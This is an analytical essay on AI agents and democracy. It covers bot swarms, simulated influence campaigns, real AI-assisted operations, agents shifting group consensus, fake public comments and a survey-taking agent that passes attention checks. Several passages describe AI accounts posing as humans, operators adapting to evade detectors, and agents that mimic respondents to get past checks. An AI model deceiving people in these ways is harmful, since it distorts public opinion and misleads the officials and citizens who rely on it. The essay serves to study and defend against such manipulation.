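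According to the draft results, the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. That figure never went through peer review, the human comparison comments were not part of a randomised trial, and the forum's users come there to have their views challenged. The stronger finding is that the accounts passed as people for months on a forum whose members argue for pleasure. But each account argued separately, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a faked majority changes minds.

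Documents about the Chinese company GoLaxy, released by a national security institute at Vanderbilt University, suggest that someone wants to build the whole system. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, describes them as showing a system for harvesting data, profiling people and running AI personas at scale. GoLaxy has denied running a bot network. Although such documents are good evidence of ambition, they don't reliably show what was achieved, as Cambridge Analytica's inflated claims demonstrated.

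### What a simulated campaign can establish

Researchers cannot ethically release a swarm on the public, so some study artificial societies instead. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network in which language models play every user. In each main run, 10,000 "civilians" read and wrote posts while 1,000 "operators" pursued a campaign. A manager agent watched the results and privately guided the operators. For comparison, the team ran the same society without operators or manager, and repeated each pair of runs 13 times.

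The simulation scores each civilian's beliefs from 0 to 10. One campaign aimed to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and each rose by about 0.13 points more than in the comparison runs. A second campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. By the end of that campaign, its topic appeared in 43% of the measured civilian posts.

These shifts follow partly from the simulation's rules. When a civilian sees a post, another language model rates how relevant and persuasive it is, and which way it pushes belief. An equation then multiplies the persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in the source, the novelty of the post and several other factors to get the change in belief. Because persuasion is built into the equation, a relevant post that favors the campaign's goal will usually move the score. The two campaigns also differed in topic and number of goals,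 so their results don't show that distrust spreads more easily than support.

Olejnik and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for testing defences, since its designers know which accounts are fake and can trace every step from a post to a change in belief. They suggest using it to test moderation and counter-campaigns, but nobody has yet reported doing so. A detector that fails in the simulation would probably also fail on a real platform, but success in the simulation would be much weaker evidence that the detector works on real platforms.

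### Influence operations in the 2026 elections

Real operations have already faked public agreement on a small scale. In 2025, OpenAI found a China-linked operation, which it named "Sneer Review", that used ChatGPT to write posts and then the comments replying to them. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the operators generated criticism of a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party, then had ChatGPT write a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work, so the operation does not appear to have been an autonomous swarm.

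In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts with likely Chinese origins (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). One produced comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other drew cartoons against American tariffs. Both groups appeared to have little or no real-world effect, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). In August, OpenAI banned Russian users who had promoted a supposed expert community, the International Burke Institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

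The operation with the widest reach that OpenAI had found by October 2026 hardly used fake crowds. Russian operatives claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report on one such event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the operatives' work, and the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

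An Iranian operation described in the same report invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. It also generated batches of political comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that OpenAI found little evidence of substantial engagement with them. Across the campaigns OpenAI examined, false stories in established media, which already have an audience, seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

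Fake accounts were numerous in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six races between 31 August and 19 October and judged roughly one in nine to be inauthentic. In the race for governor of Georgia, it judged one in four replies to the candidates' posts to be inauthentic. The overall share is close to that in the worked example, where 10 fake voices out of 111 turned the majority into a coin toss.

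But real users received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections*, and Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts had changed votes. A councillor who counted replies would have badly misjudged public opinion, but most voters would never have seen the fake accounts. Cyabra sells detection services and so has an interest in finding fake accounts, which makes its low figure for their views more credible. People ran some of the profiles, so the total does not measure the use of AI.

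Other investigators reached similar conclusions. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups on X got most of their attention from their own circles. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to sway voters, but that these appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day. The most expensive use of AI was open and domestic. Researchers counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors, backed by more than $187 million. The Democrats won easily, which makes it hard to tell whether interference failed or was too weak to affect the outcome.

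### Whether autonomous swarms exist yet

In October 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues wrote in their paper on Africa that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The operations in the 2026 reports are consistent with this, since people planned them and used AI mainly to write. In January, Marcus and colleagues had been bolder, calling the threat "not hypothetical" and pointing to an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm that American authorities disrupted in 2024. The bot farm had 968 accounts on X, but that number does not show that the accounts adapted or coordinated without human direction. Schroeder and Jonas Kunst co-wrote both papers, as well as the *Science* article and the simulation study. Much of the case for the threat thus comes from one overlapping group of researchers, whose latest paper is, to their credit, the most cautious.

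The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. OpenAI can see how people use its own models but not open models they run on their own computers, and a successful swarm would look like ordinary people. Still, a swarm that swayed millions of voters should leave traces in polls and audience figures, and nobody has found any. Small or local swarms could escape notice much more easily.

Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and machines to come first. Local people can supply trusted accounts, cultural knowledge and a sense of what will cause offence, while a model provides speed, translation and endless variations. Local people can also make up for the model's weak performance in less common languages. An activist might post an AI-written message from a campaign because he agrees with it. His opinion is real, but a reader who sees 500 similar posts will still overestimate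 how many people reached it independently.

### Detecting unlikely coordination

Older detectors looked for copied text and accounts that posted in unison. A swarm can vary its wording and timing, so Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination that would be unlikely among independent people. For example, a thousand accounts may use different words but change subjects in the same order within the same hour. A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. It targets false independence, which the effective number of voices measures.

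Real movements also coordinate. Union members may receive the same talking points and all post them right after a televised debate. Cyabra's indicators include bursts of posts around debates, mass commenting on news stories and repeated talking points, all of which could describe a well-run volunteer campaign. The company answers that genuine users do not hide who they are, but many people, especially dissidents and whistleblowers, have good reason to be anonymous.

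Even a good detector would flag many real people when fakes are rare. Suppose a swarm runs 10,000 of the million accounts in a debate. A detector that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 2% of real users would flag 9,000 fakes and 19,800 citizens, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but let more of the swarm through. The operator can also adapt by training the accounts to imitate the rhythm of a real protest.

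Detectors are likely to make more errors in many African languages because they have less data for them. They may miss a campaign or mistake local expressions for signs of manipulation. Governments may also retaliate against accurate detection. Schroeder and colleagues recall that Ugandans lost access to Facebook altogether when it suspended government-linked accounts during the country's 2021 election.

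For these reasons, a detector's score should prompt a closer look, not automatic deletion. Meanwhile, a platform could stop counting suspected accounts' likes when it ranks posts, which removes most of the benefit of a fake crowd without silencing anyone. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that let users label or hide suspicious posts, along with prompt notice to flagged accounts and a way to correct mistakes. They admit swarms could abuse the shields by reporting their opponents. Personhood credentials, which prove that an account belongs to one real person, could make fake crowds harder to create, though they would not stop a campaign from giving scripts to willing people.

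### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Somebody also has to investigate campaigns that spread across several platforms. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. Marcus and colleagues would limit its mandate to detecting when an apparent public is really a coordinated swarm. It would not judge who is right, and it would leave punishment to regulators.

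The case for such a body became stronger in 2026. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that the Trump administration had dismantled government teams that countered election interference, while OpenAI and Anthropic set up election "war rooms". OpenAI opened its centre on 29 October, five days before the vote. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who also described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. As a result, the public learns about covert campaigns largely from companies whose models the operators used or from firms that sell detection. An independent network could check these companies' claims, but only if the law gave its researchers access to platform data.

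Careful verification takes time, and a false claim about how to vote may do all its harm in the last two days of a campaign. So an observatory would probably be better at establishing what happened and helping platforms prepare for the next election than at stopping an operation in progress.

Its reports could also hurt the people swarms imitate. Americans were already roughly evenly split over data centres when the Chinese-linked comments appeared, and OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, stressed that the operation had not created the debate. But a headline about Chinese bots could help a developer dismiss real residents who worry about their bills. A careful report would therefore estimate how many of the commenters were fake, how many people saw their comments and how large the opposition is without them.

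## How agents change what mixed groups agree on

Agents can change what a group concludes even when no operator is using a swarm to push for a particular result. Suppose the city invites residents to draft a joint statement on the road charge online. Some of them send agents, each told only to find wording that the others will accept. If the agents all start with similar wording and rarely change it, the residents may adopt it simply because they keep seeing it.

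### A game of describing a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with groups of 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random and showed them all the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for closer matches. The agents were told to maximise their points but not what to call the shape. People knew they might meet AI agents, but not how many there were.

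The measure of agreement is the average similarity in meaning between the players' final-round sentences, where 1 would mean that all the sentences matched.

| Agents' share | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
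| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Three agents seem to have helped people agree, mostly by moving towards the people's wording. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. At the middle shares, neither side moved far enough for the group to agree, and at 75% agents, the group agreed on the agents' wording.

Judging by the participant numbers, each row appears to be a single group. Members of a group influence each other, so comparing individuals cannot show how much two groups with the same share of agents would differ by chance. The rise at 12.5% is therefore weak evidence. The dip in the middle is more credible, because two other groups, described below, also agreed poorly when agents running the same model made up one third of members.

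For each word still in use at the end, Chen and colleagues also looked at who had used it when it first spread, adjusting for the number of people and agents. A score of 50% means that agents and people contributed equally per head. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7%, so each agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as each person to spreading the final words.

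They repeated the calculation for concepts, meaning clusters of sentences that describe the shape in a similar way. When agents made up a third of the group, their score for concepts was only about 36%. When they made up 75%, it was 100%. The group with three agents described the figure as a sitting rabbit, whereas the group with 18 described triangles, squares and asymmetry. Part of this difference arose because agents wrote three-quarters of the sentences in the second group. But the six people in that group had also moved towards the agents' wording, and they agreed with the final description less than people in the group with three agents did.

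### Why people moved towards the agents

All the agents ran on the same model, so their descriptions were much more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted. They also changed less from round to round. A player who met several agents therefore read nearly the same sentence each time, while the people she met each wrote something different. This made copying the agents an easy way to earn more. The game gave players the full reward for matching each agent, even though eight agents on one model amount to far fewer than eight independent voices.

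People resisted the agents at first. After the game, they looked back at nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Other things being equal, they gave ratings almost half a point lower when they thought the partner was an AI. They also gave higher ratings to sentences close to the group's average, which moved towards the agents as the number of agents grew. In the 75% group, people instead gave higher ratings to partners they thought were AI. These six people appear to have conformed without being convinced, although the sample is small and they gave their ratings afterwards.

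Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' behaviour while keeping their share at one third:

- **More persistent agents.** Agents told to keep their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6%. The ratio of their influence on concepts to their influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30.
- **Agents readier to adopt.** Agents told to imitate their partners left agreement about the same, and the ratio fell to 0.34.
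- **A weaker model.** Agents on a smaller version of the model let agreement recover to 0.725, and the ratio fell to 0.46. The smaller model could not keep its descriptions steady, so people converged among themselves.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because it also rises when agents spread fewer words. Still, the results fit the idea that agents must be consistent to pull a group towards them.

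Work on mixtures of models supports this. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put strong, medium and weak models into one population and gave each its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". In all seven model families they tested, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When a larger and a smaller model each made up half of the agents, the population adopted the larger one's label 67 to 83% of the time. Larger models tend to repeat whichever label is most common in their memory, so a few contrary messages have little effect on them. In a drafting forum, residents who could afford better agents might have more say over the wording, even if everyone sent the same number of agents.

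### Conventions and bias in groups of agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times when all the participants are AI agents, which makes it easier to see how a group acquires a preference. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents choose a name from a list of letters and gave them points if they matched. Each agent was given only a record of its own last few games and was not told that it belonged to a group. One name still spread through the whole population, usually within about 15 rounds.

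Some names won more often than others, even where single agents had no preference. When agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, they first chose M 50.8% of the time, almost an even split. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how agents responded to failure, so a test of one agent with an empty memory would have missed it. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match both times chose M next in 85% of cases, but one that had failed with Q, then M, chose Q next in only 45%. Later partners then met M more often, which strengthened its lead.

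Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used the losing name. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that nobody can tell these results apart from the effects of data leakage, meaning that the models had already read about this well-known game. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that some names succeeded more than others even though single agents had treated them alike. This is a good answer on bias but a weaker one on conventions, because anyone who knew the game would expect them to emerge.

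### When a group settles on a view its members would not choose

Letters are not opinions, but agents can also lock each other into political positions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents what the rest of the group had chosen and asked them to pick one of two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the chance of picking the first position closely followed

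P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the first position's lead in the group, from −1 if nobody holds that position to 1 if everybody does. β is how strongly the majority pulls, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first position 69% of the time, so the group will usually settle on it. If 90% of the group already holds the other position, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to 8%. Because this is below the 10% who now hold the first position, the minority shrinks, and the group keeps a view it would usually not have reached from an even split.

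More than 60% of the pairs could trap a group of agents on Google's Gemma 3 in this way, and about 30% could trap ChatGPT agents. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, a large minority, to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the position those agents had imposed. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was strong, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers added and removed 225 stubborn agents.

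### Who is connected to whom

In these experiments any agent could meet or see any other, whereas real forums have a few members whom everyone reads. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) recorded how four models respond to each possible memory and used the responses to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. On the most unequal network, committed agents, which did nothing but repeat their choice, could overturn a convention with a median of 3% of the population if they held the best-connected positions. They needed 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected ones. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that an attacker may need even fewer agents by first moving the population to an intermediate convention.

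The network also changed which word won in two of 42 combinations of model and word pair. With GPT-4o, "she" beat "he" when every agent could meet every other, but "he" usually won when each agent had only four neighbours.

Agents find it harder to agree when their interests conflict. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in networks where all had to choose the same colour to earn anything, but half would earn more from red and half from blue. Open models agreed in 7.6% of games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 71%. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never agreed when they were in nine tight cliques and could not send messages.

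### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents only, launched in January 2026. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. As with human users, a few posts drew huge discussions and most faded within hours. In one analysis, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top tenth of posts received almost 97% of the upvotes.

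Researchers disagree about whether the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to each other, and that no lasting leaders emerged. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents in the site's first weeks and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on each community's norms. Both findings could be right if agents pick up a community's style but keep to the subjects in their owners' instructions.

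Moltbook is poor evidence about self-government, mainly because it has no human members whose views the agents could change. De Marzo and colleagues also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts. The site could not check whether an agent was acting on its own, so apparent agreement may come from one owner with many accounts. The number of agents active each week has also fallen by more than 90% from its peak of 124,000.

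### From naming a shape to political norms

Agents would probably influence people less on a political question than they did in the shape game. The game's players had no earlier opinion of the tangram and earned money by agreeing, whereas a resident who would have to pay the road charge has reason to resist agreeing. The players were also recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, so many may have borrowed phrases from the fluent agents for help with the language.

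An experiment on a more realistic question suggests the opposite of the dip in the shape game. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), participants passed on and rewrote statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. A network that was half human and half AI ended less polarised than an all-human one, scoring 0.20 against 0.45. But the researchers ran each of these networks only once. They ran the all-AI network 21 times, and their reported margin of error implies that its score typically varied by about 0.3 from run to run, so a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be chance.

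The shape game is most relevant to the wording of political questions. Before residents vote on the road charge, they settle what to call it and which of its effects matter. People are likely to judge a "clean-air charge" differently from a "tax on driving to work". If agents make a joint statement more general, "impacts on small businesses" may replace the example of the plumber who can't take a boiler on the bus. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment on a real policy text. Agents are likely to matter less where people already hold firm views.

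### Choosing the share of agents, labels and connections

Chen and colleagues recommend a low share of agents wherever people should determine the result, as on a deliberation platform. This is sensible, but their data do not justify a particular limit. With one model, the harm began somewhere between 12.5% and 33.3% agents, while a weaker model did no harm at 33.3%, so a stronger model might do harm at a lower share. A forum should also count messages, not just accounts. Every player in the game wrote one sentence per round, but on an open forum three agents could easily write more than 21 people do.

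The agents' instructions also affect polarisation. In Gaubert and colleagues' all-AI networks, agents told to reflect the group's likely view ended with a polarisation score of 0.36, compared with 0.57 for those told to give their own. An organiser who tells agents to reflect the group's view is therefore choosing to have them push towards agreement.

People resisted partners who seemed to be AI, and labels identifying agents would help them do this. However, Chen and colleagues did not test labels, and the resistance disappeared in the group with the most agents. Labels may therefore work only when there are few agents, which is also when agents seem most useful.

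Organisers can also keep agents out of roles whose posts everyone reads, such as summarising each thread. Splitting residents into small groups before they compare results could protect minority views from one dominant wording. But for most of the models Passaro and colleagues tested, randomly placed committed agents overturned a convention more easily in a sparse network than in one where everybody could meet.

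Using agents from several developers might make the agents less alike at the start, which would matter even more if they stood in for absent citizens. But the strongest model could still dominate the rest. Checking each agent separately would not reveal this, and neither would a small trial, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that collective bias changes with group size. A city could learn more by having some randomly chosen groups of residents draft their statement without agents and comparing the results with those from groups that used agents.

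## Agents that write to governments and answer surveys

Most residents will never join a group that drafts a statement on the road charge. A few will instead write to the council, sign a petition or answer a survey, and officials infer public opinion from these responses. An AI agent can help a resident do any of these things, but it can also do them in the name of people who have never heard of the charge.

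### What a pile of letters tells an official

Writing to a council used to take an evening, so a letter, like attendance at a public meeting, showed that someone cared. Officials assumed that many others agreed but hadn't written. The number of letters was therefore a rough guide to how many people were upset and how strongly they felt. But letters never represented the public well, because people with free time and confidence in their writing were more likely to send them.

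Cheap messages make letters a weaker guide to public opinion, even if many of the letters are real. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 50% chance that the public strongly opposes a plan. From experience, she expects at least 1,000 letters in 60% of cases where opposition is strong and in 5% of cases where it is not. If that many arrive, the chance of strong opposition rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Now suppose that in half of all cases somebody pays for 1,000 letters, whatever the public thinks. At least 1,000 letters then arrive in 80% of cases with strong opposition and in about 53% of the others, so receiving them raises her estimate only to 60%. If somebody always pays, her estimate stays at 50%.

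*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American federal agencies make rules, does not require them to consider the volume of comments. Marcum and Paine, who used to read such comments for the government, say that few comments in the largest consultations contain information that could improve a rule. But Congress never made clear whether agencies should heed public opinion or only look for relevant facts, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*. Elected boards have more reason to care about numbers, because the people who write to them also vote.

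Journalists also care about the number of comments, and until recently anyone could inflate the federal count. Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many people it represented, then added their answer, up to 999,999, to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one consultation, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The press had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

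### Fake letters before and after language models

Mass impersonation is older than modern AI. When the federal government consulted on "net neutrality", the principle that internet providers must treat all content equally, telecommunications companies paid specialist firms to generate support for their side. The firms attached stolen names to 8.5 million comments and half a million letters to Congress, according to a New York state investigation recounted in *AIs and Fake Comments* (Schneier, 2021). Language models soon removed the repetition that exposed such campaigns. In one test, a researcher submitted machine-written comments to a federal site and concluded that human readers could not tell them from the rest (*Could bots drive public policy?*, Route Fifty, 2020).

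In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent roughly 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the machine-written emails less often, but the gap was less than two percentage points. A reply shows that an office thought the message deserved an answer, not that the message changed a vote. Still, a model far weaker than today's could already take up elected officials' time.

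### The campaign against Southern California's clean-air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heaters and charged manufacturers a fee on gas ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but these rules drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

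Public records later showed that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

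The district's staff had noticed oddities. One email thanked the agency's own executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the comments, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it, Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

Five replies are weak evidence about 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone angry about the misuse of his name may be more likely to answer, while someone who never wrote may delete the query as spam. The district called the result inconclusive. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three had forgotten, since the check came months after the campaign.

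AI's role is also unclear. After the story appeared, Clevinger told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters, though CiviClick uses it elsewhere in its product and on other campaigns. He said his company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates, but cited confidentiality when asked how it had produced the comments. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those approached agreed to send one, which is not obviously implausible, so many of the emails may express real opinions. The case does establish that at least three people said they had not written messages sent in their names, and this would be just as serious if a human had written every word.

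It is also unknown whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air*, an observer of the meeting recalls that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Klink, advertising his own success in a sponsored article, claimed that the platform had been decisive.

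The board had other reasons to vote no. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early version of the newspaper's story, notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost. Klink's wider campaign had won over almost 40 local governments. Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass, and the emails may or may not have changed that many votes.

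In the same article, Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. If a vendor can promise a number of letters before any are written, that number mostly measures how much the client was willing to spend. A supporter of the rules with the same budget might have produced 20,000 emails in favour.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura found in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. On 1 April, the Los Angeles Times' opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) was still calling for one.

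Meanwhile, the story became exaggerated as people repeated it. *SB 1159* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a coalition of Californian cities and counties, which wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had denied sending them. CiviClick disputes the claim about AI, and the claim about denials rests on three people.

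### A flooded consultation and fuller inboxes in Britain

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about restrictions on tobacco and vaping and received 118,756 responses. Officials classed 90,835 of them as automated and removed them before analysing the rest. All but two of the removed responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid ones supported them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, which summarises a paper in the journal *Tobacco Control*. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%.

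The consultation withstood the attack because the attack was crude. The responses repeated the same wording and came in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses. Those clues show that the responses were automated, but not that a language model wrote them. A swarm would leave fewer clues, and a local council with no specialist staff might miss them.

Officials also face more mail from real people. A caseworker for a Labour MP thinks AI had some part in about half of the emails her office receives, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, which relays an investigation by The Guardian. The head of an association of local government lawyers said the average complaint used to be about two pages long and most are now ten times longer. One complaint ran to about 200 pages, and some cite laws that don't apply in Britain or don't exist.

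These are impressions from busy people, and the report's only hard figure is less dramatic. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. But longer submissions also add to the workload, because a resident can produce a 20-page complaint in minutes and an official still has to read it. Kommersant's *Британские учреждения столкнулись с лавиной ИИ-жалоб и обращений* notes that researchers have named the problem "agentic flooding". Another Labour MP's office has stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns to concentrate on individual letters, so constituents who use the button because they don't know how to phrase a letter will no longer get a reply.

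### People who would not have written otherwise

Some of the extra mail is welcome. The effort of writing used to keep out people who cared a great deal but worked nights, wrote poor English or had never read a planning policy. Writing was harder for people with less time and education, so it was never a fair test of how much they cared. According to the Californian committee's analysis, AI already helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, which may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

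Agents can also help people claim what they are owed. Suppose a driver has a good case against a £70 parking fine but would need six hours to find the rule and write the appeal. Many people would just pay. An agent that reads the notice, finds the rule and files the appeal may cut this to ten minutes, so the council has to answer a good appeal it would otherwise not have received. It will also receive more bad appeals, because those are just as quick to file. An increase in appeals therefore doesn't by itself show whether agents are helping people claim their rights or wasting officials' time. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative. If it stays level as the number rises, the old procedure was probably deterring people with good cases.

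The British service Objector is an example of how hard it is to separate the benefit of these agents from the burden. A couple from Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours learning the planning system to oppose the conversion of a building into a mosque. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches. Developers have long paid consultants to do similar work, so the service makes the contest between a developer and a neighbour more equal. But it does not help people who would have lived in homes that were never built, and who do not yet know they have an interest in the case.

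### Petitions and ballot initiatives

In some countries and American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a law to a popular vote. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile who studies direct democracy, has long seen such votes as a way for the public to act when its representatives will not. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026), he argues that AI makes each stage easier by drafting the legal text, finding likely signatories, directing volunteers and tailoring the campaign's messages. Initiatives would become cheaper and more frequent. He fears that campaigns would also skip the slow work of building an organisation and arguing with opponents, which gives the result much of its legitimacy.

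Altman illustrates this with an invented European country in 2029. A hidden group uses AI to write an initiative for mass deportations, gathers the signatures in days and wins 58% of the vote with the help of thousands of fake personas. The early steps are more believable than the last, because drafting and targeting are office work, which agents do well. Winning a national vote would require persuasion on a larger scale than AI persuasion experiments or known influence operations have shown, particularly once an opposing campaign responds.

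A signature requirement takes effort to meet, as writing a letter once did, because the organisers have to find the signatories. For example, a country with 5 million voters might require 100,000 signatures, and 4% of voters, or 200,000 people, might be willing to sign a particular proposal if asked. A volunteer campaign that reaches a quarter of them would get 50,000 signatures and fail. A campaign that uses AI agents to work out whom to approach might reach 60% and qualify with 120,000, although the proposal is no more popular.

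Unlike comments, signatures can be hard to fake when officials check them against the electoral register, and the proposal still has to win a vote. So the likely harm is a crowded ballot on which voters know little about most of the questions. The legislature could raise the signature threshold, but that would hurt volunteers who don't use agents. Altman prefers public-interest AI platforms, watermarks on AI-generated content and independent audits of the algorithms. Watermarks would not help much with the signature problem, since a campaign can use AI to find supporters without showing them AI-generated content.

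### Agents that answer surveys

A council that no longer trusts the messages it receives could commission a survey instead. But many online surveys use panels that anyone can join to earn a small payment, and an agent can join as easily as a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a survey-taking agent for *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The agent took on the age, education and politics of an invented person, kept its answers consistent, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

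The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. It could also feign ignorance when asked for something that is easy for a machine but impossible for most people. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

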